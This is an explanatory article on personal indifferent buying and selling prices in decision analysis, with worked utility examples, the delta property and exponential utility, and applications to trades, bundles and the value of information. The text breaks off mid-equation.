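# Personal indifferent buying and selling prices in decision analysis

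## What the two prices are and how to calculate them

Decision analysis helps a person choose among alternatives based on what they believe and want. Many of these choices involve a deal, which is a prospect with uncertain money outcomes, each with a probability, such as a lottery ticket, a lawsuit or a share in an oil well. The personal indifferent buying price (PIBP) is the most a person who does not have the deal would pay to get it. The personal indifferent selling price (PISP) is the least a person who has the deal would take to give it up. *Foundations of Decision Analysis*, a textbook by Ronald Howard and Ali Abbas (2015), uses these terms.

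A person's buying and selling prices for a deal are generally solutions to two different equations, so they can differ by a few dollars even if the person is perfectly consistent. In some cases, the two prices are equal.

### From a deal to a single number

The expected value of a deal is the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A coin toss for $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50, but many people would sell it for less because a sure sum spares them the risk. Decision analysts represent this attitude with a utility function, or u-curve, which assigns a number u to every level of total wealth so that the person prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected utility.

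SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) derives the existence of a utility function, u, from a few rules of consistent behaviour. A person first ranks all the outcomes they might face from best to worst. The utility of each outcome is the probability of getting the best outcome that would make the person indifferent between having that outcome for sure and gambling on the best against the worst. Replacing each outcome in a complicated deal with its matching gamble turns the deal into one large gamble between the best outcome and the worst. The chance of the best is then p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …, which is the deal's expected utility, so anyone who wants a better chance of the best outcome must want the deal with the higher expected utility. The scale of u is not fixed, because adding a constant to u or multiplying it by a positive number changes no ranking.

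An analyst finds a person's utility curve by asking which sure sums and gambles the person is indifferent between. In SmartOrg's example, the analyst sets u($0) = 0 and u($10,000) = 1, then asks which sure sum would be as good as a 0.7 chance of $10,000 and a 0.3 chance of nothing. An answer of $5,000 means that u($5,000) = 0.7, and further questions supply more points. SmartOrg warns that people "get unduly alarmed by numbers with a negative sign", which puts a spurious kink in the curve at zero. It suggests including a fixed sum in the venture to move the zero point. That makes sense if total wealth is what matters, since a gain of zero only marks the person's current wealth.

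The $5,000 in that example is a certain equivalent, the sure amount a person values exactly as much as a deal they own. For an owned deal, it equals the PISP. Poh (2024) teaches this framework in *TIE4203 Decision Analysis in Industrial & Operations Management* at the National University of Singapore, and the exercises on the course site use the two names interchangeably. In one exercise, from *Solutions to Chapter 4 Exercises* (2025), a woman called Connie has utilities of 0.3 for $25, 0.5 for $40 and 0.8 for $70. If she owns a deal that pays $70 with probability q and $25 otherwise, her selling price is exactly $40 when 0.5 = 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q), which gives q = 0.4. The expected value of that deal is $43, so Connie would give up $3 on average to avoid the uncertainty.

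### "Personal", "indifferent", "buying" and "selling"

A PIBP or PISP is specific to one person in one situation rather than set by a market, so two people can value the same deal very differently. In *Solutions to Chapter 6 Exercises* (2025), also from Poh's site, a deal pays $80 with probability 0.7 and loses $40 otherwise, for an expected value of $44. Its owner, Daniel, has $20, so a loss would put him in debt. Because his utility function is six times as steep below zero wealth as above it, he would sell for as little as $14.00. Mad Dog, who likes risk, would pay up to $59.90. A middleman who knew both prices could buy from Daniel, sell to Mad Dog and make as much as $45.90. Abbas (2018) notes in *Preference, Value, and Utility* that one person's value for something may also change with time, wealth or information.

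"Indifferent" means that the person has no preference either way at exactly that price. Lewandowski (2013), in *Risk Attitudes, Buying and Selling Price for a Lottery and Simple Strategies*, describes the buying price as a threshold up to which the person accepts the deal and above which they reject it. This makes the PIBP a poor guide to what somebody should offer in a negotiation. A buyer who pays the full PIBP is no better off than before and would benefit only by paying less. An owner who sells at exactly the PISP is also no better off.

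The last distinction is whether the person already has the deal. A buying price is for someone who doesn't have it, and a selling price is for someone who does. Abbas treats the selling price as the basic one: "The value of a prospect is the personal indifference selling price of the prospect." (The literature uses both "indifferent" and "indifference" with the same meaning.) Abbas's reason is that people own the alternatives they are choosing among, so they value each one by what it would take for them to give it up. If a mountain bike is worth $800 to its owner, the owner would be just as happy with $800 more and no bike, everything else staying the same.

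### The two equations

Let W be the person's wealth leaving the deal aside, x the deal's uncertain payoff, and E the expectation over its outcomes. The selling price s and the buying price b are the solutions of

PISP: u(W + s) = E u(W + x)

PIBP: E u(W + x − b) = u(W)

In the first equation, the left-hand side describes an owner who has sold the deal for s, and the right-hand side describes the same owner if they keep it. In the second, the left-hand side describes someone who has bought the deal for b, and the right-hand side describes someone who has not bought it and still has W.

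The selling price s is easier to calculate than the buying price because s appears only once in its equation, in the term u(W + s). You can find it by computing the expected utility of keeping the deal, reading the sure wealth with that utility off the utility curve, and subtracting W.

The buying price resists this treatment. A buyer pays the fee whatever happens afterwards, so b comes off every outcome. For a deal that pays x₁ with probability p and x₂ otherwise, the equation reads

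p u(W + x₁ − b) + (1 − p) u(W + x₂ − b) = u(W)

and b now sits inside u twice. With ten outcomes it would sit there ten times. For a few utility functions some algebra gets it out; otherwise one has to try values of b until the two sides match. At least the search cannot end at two different answers. A higher fee lowers the person's final wealth in every case, so it lowers the expected utility, and at most one fee can bring that down to exactly u(W).

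Suppose someone with $100 and the utility function u(w) = ln w, the natural logarithm of wealth, is considering the coin toss that pays $100 or nothing.

If they own the toss and keep it, they end up with $200 or $100. The expected utility is ½ ln 200 + ½ ln 100, or about 4.952. The sure wealth with that utility is e^4.952, which is √(200 × 100), or $141.42. Subtracting the $100 they have anyway leaves a PISP of $41.42.

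Now suppose that they have the $100 and no toss. The buying equation is

½ ln(200 − b) + ½ ln(100 − b) = ln 100

Doubling both sides and exponentiating gives (200 − b)(100 − b) = 10,000, or b² − 300b + 10,000 = 0. The roots are 38.20 and 261.80. The larger root would leave the buyer with negative wealth in both cases, where the logarithm is undefined, so the PIBP is $38.20.

Both prices are below the expected value of $50, as they should be for a risk-averse person, and they differ by $3.22. The table shows the buyer's position at several fees. The last column gives the sure wealth this person would find exactly as good as having paid the fee and holding the toss.

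| Fee paid | Wealth after a win | Wealth after a loss | Equally good sure wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200.00 | $100.00 | $141.42 |
| $30.00 | $170.00 | $70.00 | $109.09 |
| $38.20 | $161.80 | $61.80 | $100.00 |
| $41.42 | $158.58 | $58.58 | $96.38 |
| $50.00 | $150.00 | $50.00 | $86.60 |

The top row repeats the selling calculation, which takes no fee off the two possible outcomes. With the toss for free, this person is as well off as with $141.42, which is $41.42 more than they started with. A buyer's outcomes are both lower by the fee, so the buying price has to be calculated from those lower figures. Paying $41.42 would be too much, because it would leave this person only as well off as with $96.38, which is equivalent to losing $3.62.

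Both prices can be negative, even when the deal's expected value is positive. Burke, another character in *Solutions to Chapter 6 Exercises*, has logarithmic utility and starts with $20. He faces even chances of winning $15 and losing $9, an expected gain of $3. Keeping the deal would leave him with $35 or $11, which is as good to him as a sure $19.62, so his PISP is minus $0.38. If he already owned the deal, he would pay up to 38 cents to get rid of it. The buying equation, (35 − b)(11 − b) = 400, gives a PIBP of minus $0.32, so someone would have to pay him 32 cents to take the deal.

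### A buyer who would pay more than a seller would ask

Unlike in the coin-toss example, a selling price can be lower than the buying price, even for a deal that everyone would be glad to have. *Tutorial #6* (2024), an exercise sheet from Poh's course, introduces Susan, who has $200 and the utility function u(w) = w²/2000 for wealth w ≥ 0. Her deal pays $50 with probability 0.5 and $25 with probability 0.25, and loses $50 with probability 0.25. Its expected value is $18.75.

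For the selling price, the 2000 cancels from both sides and leaves

(200 + s)² = 0.25 × 225² + 0.5 × 250² + 0.25 × 150² = 49,531.25

The square root is 222.56, so Susan's PISP is $22.56. For the buying price the fee comes off all three outcomes:

200² = 0.25(225 − b)² + 0.5(250 − b)² + 0.25(150 − b)²

Multiplying out gives 4b² − 1750b + 38,125 = 0, with roots 22.99 and 414.51. The second would put Susan's wealth below zero, where her utility function does not apply, so her PIBP is $22.99.

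Susan's curve gets steeper as wealth rises, which means she is risk-seeking, and both of her prices are above the expected value. Unusually, her buying price is 43 cents higher than her selling price. At a price of $22.80, she would buy the deal if she didn't have it and sell it if she did.

Nobody can profit by selling Susan the deal for $22.80 and buying it back for $22.56, because $22.56 is her selling price when she has $200 and the deal. If she buys the deal for $22.80, she has $177.20 and the deal, and her selling price is then $22.99, so she would refuse to sell it back for $22.80. Abbas calls the general version of this the "cycle of ownership". Somebody who buys a thing at exactly their buying price will then have a selling price equal to what they just paid, and somebody who sells at exactly their selling price would be indifferent to buying back at once for the same sum. For example,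 a person who has just paid $38.20 for the coin toss has $61.80 left, and the least they would then accept for it is $38.20. This equality is consistent with the gap between $38.20 and $41.42, because the cycle compares prices before and after a trade, when the person's cash has changed by the amount of the trade, while the two equations above use the same W for the buyer and the seller.

Susan's case also shows why the rejected roots matter. Lewandowski adds a condition to the definitions: both sides of each equation must be defined for the utility function, and a solution must exist. With logarithmic utility, the buying equation always has a solution, because expected utility falls without limit as the fee brings the worst outcome close to zero wealth. With Susan's function, it can have none. Suppose she has only $10 and is offered the coin toss for $100 or nothing. The most she can pay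 without risking negative wealth is $10, and even at that fee she strictly prefers to buy, so no fee within her means leaves her indifferent. Her selling price for the toss still exists and is $68.10.

### Where the prices and their names come from

Both prices are older than Howard and Abbas's names for them. Pratt, in *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964; 2013 reprint), used the risk premium π, the amount by which the sure equivalent of a risk falls short of its expected value. In the notation used here, u(W + E x − π) = E u(W + x), so the selling price is E x − π. A reader's summary, *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2024), notes that this cash equivalent must be distinguished from the "bid price", another name for the PIBP.

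Pratt also approximated the premium as half the variance of the risk multiplied by a measure of how sharply the utility function bends at the relevant wealth. For logarithmic utility, that measure is 1/w. The coin toss has a variance of 2,500 and leaves its owner with $150 on average, so the approximate premium is 2,500 / (2 × 150), or $8.33, and the approximate selling price is $41.67. The exact figures are $8.58 and $41.42. The approximation is close even though Pratt derived it for very small risks and this toss could double the person's money.

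The terms "buying price" and "selling price" go back to Howard Raiffa's 1968 lectures, *Decision Analysis*, and Lewandowski credits Raiffa with the definitions. Decision analysts still use the terms. *Valuation of Research and Development Projects Using Buying and Selling Prices*, for example, offers generalised definitions for research projects. Economists usually call the buying price willingness to pay and the selling price willingness to accept. Lewandowski notes that these names are common in experimental work and in theories that depart from expected utility. The two sets of terms can refer to numbers obtained in different ways. Anyone who knows u, W and x can calculate a PISP without asking its owner anything further, whereas a willingness to accept in an experiment is usually a figure that a participant has stated or revealed by a choice.

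## When the two prices must be equal

A person's buying and selling prices for a deal are equal if their wealth doesn't affect how they value deals. Decision analysts call this condition the delta property. Only linear and exponential utility functions satisfy it, and anyone with another utility function will have different buying and selling prices for at least some deals.

### The delta property

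If we add $50 to both outcomes of the coin toss for $100 or nothing, it pays $150 or $50, and one might expect its owner to value it at exactly $50 more. A person has the delta property if adding any fixed sum d to every outcome of any deal raises their certain equivalent for that deal by d.

Someone with logarithmic utility and $100 does not have the delta property. They value the original toss at $41.42 and the improved one at √(250 × 150) − 100, or $93.65, which is $52.23 more. The increase exceeds the added $50 by $2.23 because risk bothers this person less when they have more money.

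An owner ends up in the same position whether someone adds $50 to each outcome of the toss or gives them $50 in cash. The delta property therefore means that certain equivalents do not depend on wealth. Lewandowski's equivalent condition is that wealth never affects whether the person accepts a gamble. Logarithmic utility does not meet this condition, because someone with $90 would turn down an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50, while someone with $110 would accept it.

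Very few utility functions meet this condition. If certain equivalents do not depend on wealth, a person who becomes richer by d still ranks all deals as before, so the functions u(x + d) and u(x) must produce the same ranking. Two utility functions rank every deal alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Hence, for all x and d,

u(x + d) = a(d) + k(d) u(x)

where a and k can depend on d but not on x. Differentiating with respect to x, once and then again, gives

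u′(x + d) = k(d) u′(x)

u″(x + d) = k(d) u″(x)

and dividing one by the other gets rid of k:

u″(x + d) / u′(x + d) = u″(x) / u′(x)

The ratio u″/u′ is therefore the same at every level of wealth. Its negative, r, is Pratt's measure of absolute risk aversion. If r is zero, u″ is zero and u is a straight line. Otherwise u′ is proportional to e^(−rx), which makes u an exponential function.

Shachter and Mandelbaum state this theorem in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility* (1996) and credit it to Pratt. Abbas and Hazen prove a version that needs only the first derivative in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*. The equation u′(x + d) = k(d) u′(x) means that marginal utility, scaled to equal 1 at zero, turns sums into products. The only continuous functions that do this are exponentials, including constants (r = 0). Abbas and Hazen's version also covers people who have the property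 only above some minimum outcome. For them, u must be linear or exponential above that minimum but can take other shapes below it.

### Exponential utility and risk tolerance

For a risk-averse person with the delta property, we can write u(x) = −e^(−x/ρ). The constant ρ equals 1/r, and decision analysts call it the risk tolerance. It is an amount of money, and a larger ρ means less aversion to risk.

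Put this function into the selling equation and wealth cancels:

e^(−(W + s)/ρ) = E e^(−(W + x)/ρ)

e^(−s/ρ) = E e^(−x/ρ)

s = −ρ ln E e^(−x/ρ)

In the buying equation, E e^(−(W + x − b)/ρ) = e^(−W/ρ), the same factor e^(−W/ρ) cancels. The fee b is a constant, so it comes out of the expectation, and solving for it gives b = −ρ ln E e^(−x/ρ), which is also the selling price. This formula avoids the search for b that other utility functions require. With linear utility, both prices equal the expected value of x.

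Suppose a person's risk tolerance is $100. For the toss that pays $100 or nothing, E e^(−x/100) is ½(0.3679 + 1), or 0.6839, and −100 ln 0.6839 is $37.99. That is the most the person would pay for the toss and the least they would sell it for, whether they have $100 or $1 million. A risk tolerance of $50 would lower both prices to $28.31, and one of $1,000 would raise them to $48.75. Multiplying the payoffs and the risk tolerance by the same factor multiplies both prices by that factor, so a toss for $1 million is worth about $379,900 to someone with a risk tolerance of $1 million.

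Risk-seeking people can also have the delta property, with a negative r. Mad Dog, whose utility function is 2^(x/50), is an example. *Solutions to Chapter 6 Exercises* computes Mad Dog's buying price of $59.90 by finding the certain equivalent.

An analyst who knows that a person has the delta property can find the person's utility function from a single answer. In another of these exercises, somebody is indifferent between accepting and declining a deal that wins $2 with probability 0.8 and loses $2 with probability 0.2. Then 1 = 0.8e^(−2/ρ) + 0.2e^(2/ρ). Substituting y = e^(2/ρ) gives y² − 5y + 4 = 0, whose roots are 4 and 1. A root of 1 would mean an infinite risk tolerance, but a risk-neutral person would value this deal at $1.20, not $0. So y = 4, and the risk tolerance ρ is $1.44.

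*Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) describes a rougher test that Howard suggested. A person's risk tolerance is approximately the stake at which they are indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of winning the stake or losing half of it. For an exponential utility function with a risk tolerance of $100, the exact stake is $96.24. The test is exact for logarithmic utility, where risk tolerance equals wealth.

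The delta property also lets a person ignore uncertainty about their wealth, as long as that uncertainty is independent of the deal. If wealth is a random amount Z, then E e^(−(Z + x)/ρ) equals E e^(−Z/ρ) × E e^(−x/ρ), and the factor containing Z cancels just as W did. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) includes a proof of the converse. An expected-utility maximiser who never prefers less money to more must have a linear or exponential utility function if adding an independent zero-mean risk to both of two options never changes which one they prefer.

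### A buyer is poorer by the fee

For everyone else, the two prices can differ because a buyer has to pay. Let B(W, x) and S(W, x) be the buying and selling prices of deal x at wealth W. Someone who pays b for the deal has V = W − b left in cash. In terms of V, the buying equation E u(W + x − b) = u(W) becomes

E u(V + x) = u(V + b)

which is the selling equation for an owner whose other wealth is V. Hence Lewandowski's identity:

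B(W, x) = S(W − B(W, x), x)

As in the cycle of ownership, a person's buying price equals the price at which they would sell after paying it. With logarithmic utility, an owner with $61.80 left after paying for the toss is more risk-averse than one with $100, and so would sell it for $38.20 rather than $41.42. With the delta property, having $38.20 less would not change the selling price, so B and S would be equal.

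An analyst who knows how the selling price varies with wealth can also use the identity to calculate one price from the other. In *An exact relation between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, Weber (2003) derives a relation of this kind for welfare changes in general, using income instead of wealth.

### Equal prices for every deal imply the delta property

If the delta property holds, the two prices are equal. We can prove the converse by adding a sure sum d to every outcome of a deal and examining how each price changes.

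A buyer can pay d more for the improved deal and end up with exactly the same prospects as before. So, whatever the utility function,

B(W, x + d) = B(W, x) + d

An owner of the improved deal is in the position of someone with wealth W + d who owns the original one. Selling it must bring them to the same sure wealth, which gives

S(W, x + d) = S(W + d, x) + d

Adding $50 to the toss raises the logarithmic person's buying price by exactly $50, from $38.20 to $88.20. Their selling price rises from $41.42 to $93.65, which is the added $50 plus the $43.65 they would want for the original toss if they had $150. The gap between the prices widens from $3.22 to $5.45, even though the added $50 is certain.

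Now suppose that somebody's buying and selling prices are equal for every deal at one level of wealth, W. They must be equal for x + d in particular, so the right-hand sides of the two formulas are equal, and cancelling d leaves

S(W + d, x) = B(W, x)

The right-hand side does not contain d, so the selling price of any deal x is the same at every wealth W + d, which is the delta property. Lewandowski states the equivalence for prices that agree at all wealth levels, but agreement at a single level is enough, because adding a sure sum to a deal has the same effect as changing the person's wealth.

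The term "delta property" usually means a condition on the certain equivalent, which is the selling price, and most utility functions do not satisfy it. Lewandowski uses the term for the formula for B above, which can cause confusion, and says that the buying price "exhibits the so called delta property" whatever the person's attitude to risk.

### Single deals with equal prices

The proof requires the prices to agree for every deal. They can agree for a particular deal without the delta property.

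The simplest case is a sure sum. Anybody would pay up to $20 for a certain $20 and sell it for no less.

The two prices are also equal when the owner of a deal is indifferent between keeping it and giving it away. Then E u(W + x) = u(W), so a price of zero solves both the selling and buying equations. For example, suppose someone with logarithmic utility and $100 considers a deal with even chances of winning $100 and losing $50. Both prices are zero because √(200 × 50) = 100, even though the expected gain is $25.

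The two prices can also be equal because none of a deal's outcomes reach the part of the utility function where risk aversion changes. Daniel's utility function, for example, is straight except for a bend at zero wealth. With $20, he would buy or sell an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10 for its expected value of $5, since he would still have $5 if he bought it and lost. But his earlier deal could lose him $40 and put him in debt, so his buying price for it, $5.60, is lower than his selling price, $14.00.

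Specialists have overlooked the distinction between some deals and all deals. In 1999, Hazen and Sounderpandian claimed that utility must be linear or exponential if buying and selling prices rank sources of information in the same order. The claim is true if the rankings match in all decision problems with the same utility function, but *Ordinal Equivalence of Buying and Selling Prices for Information* (Hazen, 2025) gives counterexamples where they match only within a particular problem.

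### Which price is higher, and by how much

Most economists expect people to show decreasing absolute risk aversion, meaning that they mind a given money risk less as they get richer. Logarithmic utility has this property. The selling price of a deal then rises with wealth. If B is positive, the buyer is poorer after paying, so B, which equals S(W − B, x), is less than S(W, x). If B is negative, the person is richer after being paid to take the deal, so B is greater than S(W, x).

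For an unwelcome deal with even chances of losing $50 and losing nothing, the logarithmic PISP at a wealth of $100 is √(50 × 100) − 100, or −$29.29, and the PIBP is −$28.08. The owner would pay up to $29.29 to get rid of the deal, but someone without it would take it on for as little as $28.08, because the payment would leave them with more wealth if the loss occurred.

If risk aversion increases with wealth, all of this reverses. For example, the utility function u(w) = w − w²/1000, for wealth below $500, describes risk aversion that increases with wealth. At a wealth of $100, it gives a buying price of $46.86 for the coin toss and a selling price of $46.45. The same effect explains why Susan, the risk-seeker, would pay 43 cents more for her deal than she would sell it for. Her taste for risk weakens as she gets richer, so paying for the deal strengthens it.

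The size of the gap depends on how fast the selling price changes with wealth. For a small fee, S(W − B, x) is about S(W, x) minus B times the slope of S in wealth, so

S − B ≈ B × (slope of S in wealth)

This is exact for Daniel's deal with the possible $40 loss, because his selling price is linear in wealth over the relevant range. It rises by $1.50 for each extra dollar he has, and $5.60 × 1.5 is $8.40, the difference between his $14.00 selling price and his $5.60 buying price. His buying price rises by only 60 cents for each extra dollar. Lewandowski proves that the buying price always rises by less than a dollar per dollar of wealth when the utility function is smooth and has decreasing absolute risk aversion.

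The table gives the logarithmic prices of the toss for $100 or nothing.

| Wealth | PIBP | PISP | Gap | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $38.20 | $41.42 | $3.22 | $2.32 |
| $300 | $45.86 | $46.41 | $0.55 | $0.48 |
| $1,000 | $48.75 | $48.81 | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| $10,000 | $49.88 | $49.88 | under $0.01 | under $0.01 |

The estimate is too low at $100 because the slope gets steeper as the fee reduces the buyer's wealth. Once the deal is small compared with wealth, ten times the wealth shrinks the gap to about a hundredth. By Pratt's approximation, the risk premium here is inversely proportional to wealth, so its slope is inversely proportional to the square of wealth.

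### When the delta property is a fair approximation

Constant risk aversion at every level of wealth is hard to believe. Someone with exponential utility and a risk tolerance of $100 would refuse to pay $70 for an even chance of winning $10 million. The price of an even chance at a prize never exceeds 100 ln 2, or $69.31, however large the prize. This price doesn't depend on the person's wealth, so a billionaire with this utility function would also refuse.

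Survey evidence also goes against the delta property. *Risk Aversion, Wealth, and Background Risk* (Guiso and Paiella, 2008) measured households' risk aversion from their stated buying prices for a risky security. Richer households were less risk-averse in absolute terms, with an estimated elasticity to consumption of about 0.7, so a household that consumes twice as much would have about 38% less absolute risk aversion. Households more likely to face income uncertainty were more risk-averse, whereas people with the delta property would ignore an independent risk to their income.

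An analyst only needs the delta property to be roughly true over the range of wealth that the deal and the fee could cover, and for many decisions that range is narrow. Smith reports that Howard, interviewing top executives, typically found corporate risk tolerances of about one-sixth of the book value of equity. A firm with equity of $600 million would then have a risk tolerance of $100 million and would value an even chance of $1 million or nothing at about $498,750. If its risk tolerance stayed at one-sixth of its equity as its equity changed, its buying and selling prices would differ by about $1. Smith argues that large companies with diversified shareholders should have much larger risk tolerances than this, which would make the difference even smaller.

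The approximation is less accurate when a deal is large relative to wealth. The result then depends on the wealth at which the risk tolerance is measured, and no single risk tolerance gives both prices correctly. At a wealth of $100, the logarithmic person has a risk tolerance of $100, and the exponential formula gives $37.99 for the toss. That is close to their buying price of $38.20 but well below their selling price of $41.42. An owner of the toss has an average wealth of $150, and a risk tolerance of $150 gives $41.82, which is close to the selling price but well above the buying price.

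The exponential approximation is least accurate when losses could be large. In a simulation study, Kirkwood (2004), *Approximating Risk Aversion in Decision Analysis Applications*, found that an exponential function is accurate enough for many decision analyses. Kirkwood makes an exception for decisions with at least as much downside risk as upside potential, where the analyst may need to study the person's utility function in more detail. For example, with a risk tolerance of $100, the exponential formula values an even chance of winning or losing $90 at −$35.98. Someone with logarithmic utility and $100 would need to be paid $34.54 to take this gamble, which is close to the formula's value. But if they already owned it, they would pay up to $56.41 to get out, because losing would leave them with only $10.

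*Constant Exchange Risk Properties* describes a weaker condition than constant absolute risk aversion. It allows six kinds of utility function, including the sum of a linear and an exponential function. With suitable constants, that sum is risk-averse at low wealth and approaches risk neutrality as wealth grows, so it avoids the billionaire's refusal. However, wealth no longer cancels, so the analyst has to solve for the two prices separately again.

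## Which price to use for a deal, a bundle or information

A person uses their personal indifferent selling price (PISP) to decide whether to sell a deal they own, and their personal indifferent buying price (PIBP) to decide whether to buy one. They also use PISPs to choose between several free deals, even though they own none of them yet. They will own the deal they choose without having paid for it, so the deal with the highest PISP has the highest expected utility.

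### How the two prices can rank deals differently

Suppose that someone with logarithmic utility and $100 can choose between a sure $40 and the coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. If the choice were a gift, they would take the toss, because its PISP is $41.42. But if they had to buy one, they would pay up to $40 for the sure $40 and only $38.20 for the toss.

If both are for sale at the same price p, the choice depends on p. The toss would leave the buyer with $200 − p or $100 − p, and the sure sum would leave them with $140 − p. They prefer the toss when

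(200 − p)(100 − p) > (140 − p)²

which simplifies to p < 20. A buyer who pays exactly $20 has $80 left, and at that wealth the toss is worth exactly $40 to its owner. A higher price leaves the buyer poorer and more averse to the risk, so they prefer the sure sum.

Any sure sum between a deal's two prices produces a reversal like this. Two uncertain deals can also produce one. Lewandowski (2014), in *Buying and selling price for risky lotteries and expected utility theory*, compares an even chance of $100 with a 75% chance of $40, for someone whose utility function is −1/w. At a wealth of $60, the prices are:

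| Deal | PISP | PIBP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100 | $27.27 | $21.69 |
| 75% chance of $40 | $25.71 | $23.54 |

The two prices rank the deals differently when this person's wealth is between $50 and $75. Below $50, the safer deal ranks higher by both prices, and above $75 the riskier one does.

A PIBP shows only whether buying a deal is better than not buying it, so it can mislead a buyer who is choosing between deals with different price tags. Suppose the toss costs $5 and the sure $40 costs $6. Subtracting each cost from the PIBP gives $33.20 for the toss and $34 for the sure sum, so the sure sum looks better. However, buying the toss would leave the buyer as well off as having √(195 × 95), or $136.11, for certain, while buying the sure sum would leave them with $134. To compare purchases, the buyer has to subtract each cost from the outcomes and compare the resulting certain equivalents.

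### Why the reversal is not a money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that a person willingly accepts but that leaves them with their original holdings and less money. A person whose preference between two deals depends on the price might seem vulnerable to one.

Suppose a trader sells the toss to the logarithmic person for $38. The buyer now has $62 and the toss, which they value the same as $100.22 in cash. At this wealth they prefer a sure $40 to the toss, so the trader offers to swap, for a fee. The swap would bring the buyer to $102, so they would pay at most $1.78 for it. Even at that fee, the trader has received $39.78 in total, paid out $40 and got the toss back, losing 22 cents.

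No other series of trades would work either. An expected-utility maximiser accepts a trade only if it doesn't lower the expected utility of everything they have, and returning to the same holdings with less cash would lower it. In the cycle of ownership, for example, a buyer who had paid $38.20 for the toss would sell it for $38.20 and be back where they started.

Economists usually use the term "preference reversal" for a different pattern, in which someone chooses one deal over another but states a higher selling price for the one they turned down. Expected utility rules this out because PISPs rank deals in the same order as free choices. Lewandowski proves that a trader can exploit this pattern if it persists over a range of wealth. Suppose someone prefers the safer of two deals but would sell it for $25 and the riskier one for $30. If they own the riskier deal, they will pay 10 cents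 to swap it for the safer one, sell that for $25, and buy back the riskier one for, say, $27. They end up with the deal they started with and $2.10 less.

### Trade between two people

A sale can benefit both sides if the buyer's PIBP is higher than the owner's PISP. Daniel would sell his deal for as little as $14.00 and Mad Dog would pay up to $59.90, so they have $45.90 to share. At a price of $30, Daniel gains $16.00 and Mad Dog gains $29.90. If Mad Dog owned the deal instead, there would be no sale, because he would want at least $59.90 and Daniel would pay only $5.60.

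Two people with the same utility function and the same cash may be unable to trade. If two people with logarithmic utility each have $100 and one also owns the toss, the owner wants at least $41.42 and the other will pay at most $38.20. A buyer with the same utility function would need at least $141.42 in cash to meet the owner's price, which would leave them with $100. By contrast, if two people with Susan's utility function each have $200 and one also owns Susan's deal, both could gain from a sale at $22.80, because the PIBP of $22.99 is higher than the PISP of $22.56.

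### Bundles

For someone with the delta property, the certain equivalent of a bundle of independent deals is the sum of the deals' certain equivalents. *Solutions to Chapter 6 Exercises* proves this for two deals by treating the first as resolved before the second. Whatever the first deal pays, its owner still has the second, and by the delta property the payment and the second deal together are worth the payment plus the second deal's certain equivalent. The bundle is therefore as good as the first deal with the second's certain equivalent added to every outcome. Applying the delta property again gives the sum of the two certain equivalents.

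One of these exercises has two independent deals. Deal A has even chances of winning $15 or losing $9, and deal B has even chances of winning $25 or losing $10. Stan, who is risk-neutral, values A at $3, B at $7.50 and the bundle at $10.50.

The values do not add for Burke, who has logarithmic utility and $20. His certain equivalents are −$0.38 for A and $1.21 for B, but −$4.76 for the bundle. He would accept B alone but refuse the two together, because losing both would leave him with only $1. His PIBP for the bundle is −$1.60, so he would accept it if paid $1.60, but if he already owned it, he would pay up to $4.76 to get rid of it. The $1.60 is worth so much to him because it raises his worst-case wealth from $1 to $2.60.

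Lewandowski's 2013 paper shows that a risk-averse person's buying price for n copies of a deal, all with the same outcome, is less than n times their buying price for one. Selling prices do not always follow this rule. In Lewandowski's example, a person starts with nothing and has a utility function of 2w for wealth w below $1 and w/2 + 3/2 above it. When an even chance of $5 becomes an even chance of $10, their selling price rises from $1 to $3.50, while their buying price rises only from $1.60 to $2.60.

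### Deals that are correlated with existing holdings

The value of a deal can depend on what else a person owns, even with the delta property. Let y be the uncertain payoff of their other holdings, x the payoff of the deal, and CE the certain equivalent. With exponential utility, a buyer's fee b and a seller's price s satisfy

CE(x + y) − b = CE(y)

CE(y) + s = CE(x + y)

so both prices equal CE(x + y) − CE(y). If x and y are independent, this is just CE(x), but otherwise it can be higher or lower. The table shows what a toss that pays $100 on heads is worth to someone with a risk tolerance of $100.

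| Other holdings | PIBP and PISP of the toss |
|---|---|
| None, or independent of the toss | $37.99 |
| $100 if the same toss lands heads | $18.63 |
| $100 if the same toss lands tails | $62.01 |

A bet that pays $100 on heads works as insurance for someone who already holds the tails deal, because the two together guarantee $100. The bet is then worth more than its expected value of $50, even to a risk-averse person. If the person already holds another bet on heads instead, the new one only raises the stakes.

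In mathematical finance, y is the investor's "random endowment". *Optimal Investment with an Unbounded Random Endowment and Utility-Based Pricing* (2007) shows that, under certain conditions, such an investor has exactly one indifferent purchase price for a financial claim. *Optimal investment and contingent claim valuation with exponential disutility under proportional transaction costs* (2019) defines the seller's price as the lowest price at which the investor could sell a claim without becoming worse off. The word "seller" can be confusing, because the investor may be issuing the claim rather than giving up one they own. Someone with a risk tolerance of $100 and no other holdings would sell a toss they owned for $37.99, but would want $62.01 to issue one, because they would have to pay out $100 on heads.

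### The value of information

Howard calls perfect information about an uncertainty "clairvoyance". Its value is a PIBP, the most a person would pay to learn the answer before deciding. Free information cannot have negative value to an expected-utility maximiser deciding alone, because they can ignore it.

When the delta property holds, the value of information is the certain equivalent of the decision with free information minus the certain equivalent without it. In an example from *Solutions to Chapter 6 Exercises*, Rex has exponential utility with a risk tolerance of $5,000. He can take $250 or a gamble that pays $275 with probability 0.3 and otherwise lets him choose between $107 and an uncertainty D, which pays $375 or $100 with equal probability.

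Without information, Rex takes the $250. If he could learn D's outcome for free before choosing, he would gamble when the outcome was $375 and take the $250 when it was $100. The certain equivalent of this plan is $297.17, so clairvoyance on D is worth $47.17.

The information would be worth nothing if Rex could learn D's outcome only after he had started gambling. It would let him avoid the $100 outcome by taking $107, but the gamble would then be worth $249.92, 8 cents less than the sure $250, so he would still take the $250.

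Subtraction does not give the exact value for Paulina, who faces the same choice with $1,000 and the utility function w²/10,000. The fee has to come off every outcome before her expected utility is calculated. The exercise asks whether she should pay $15 for clairvoyance on D. Paying would raise her expected utility from 157.29 to 164.81, so she should. To find the most she would pay, we multiply the utilities by 10,000 and solve

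0.35(1375 − b)² + 0.15(1275 − b)² + 0.5(1250 − b)² = 1,572,906.25

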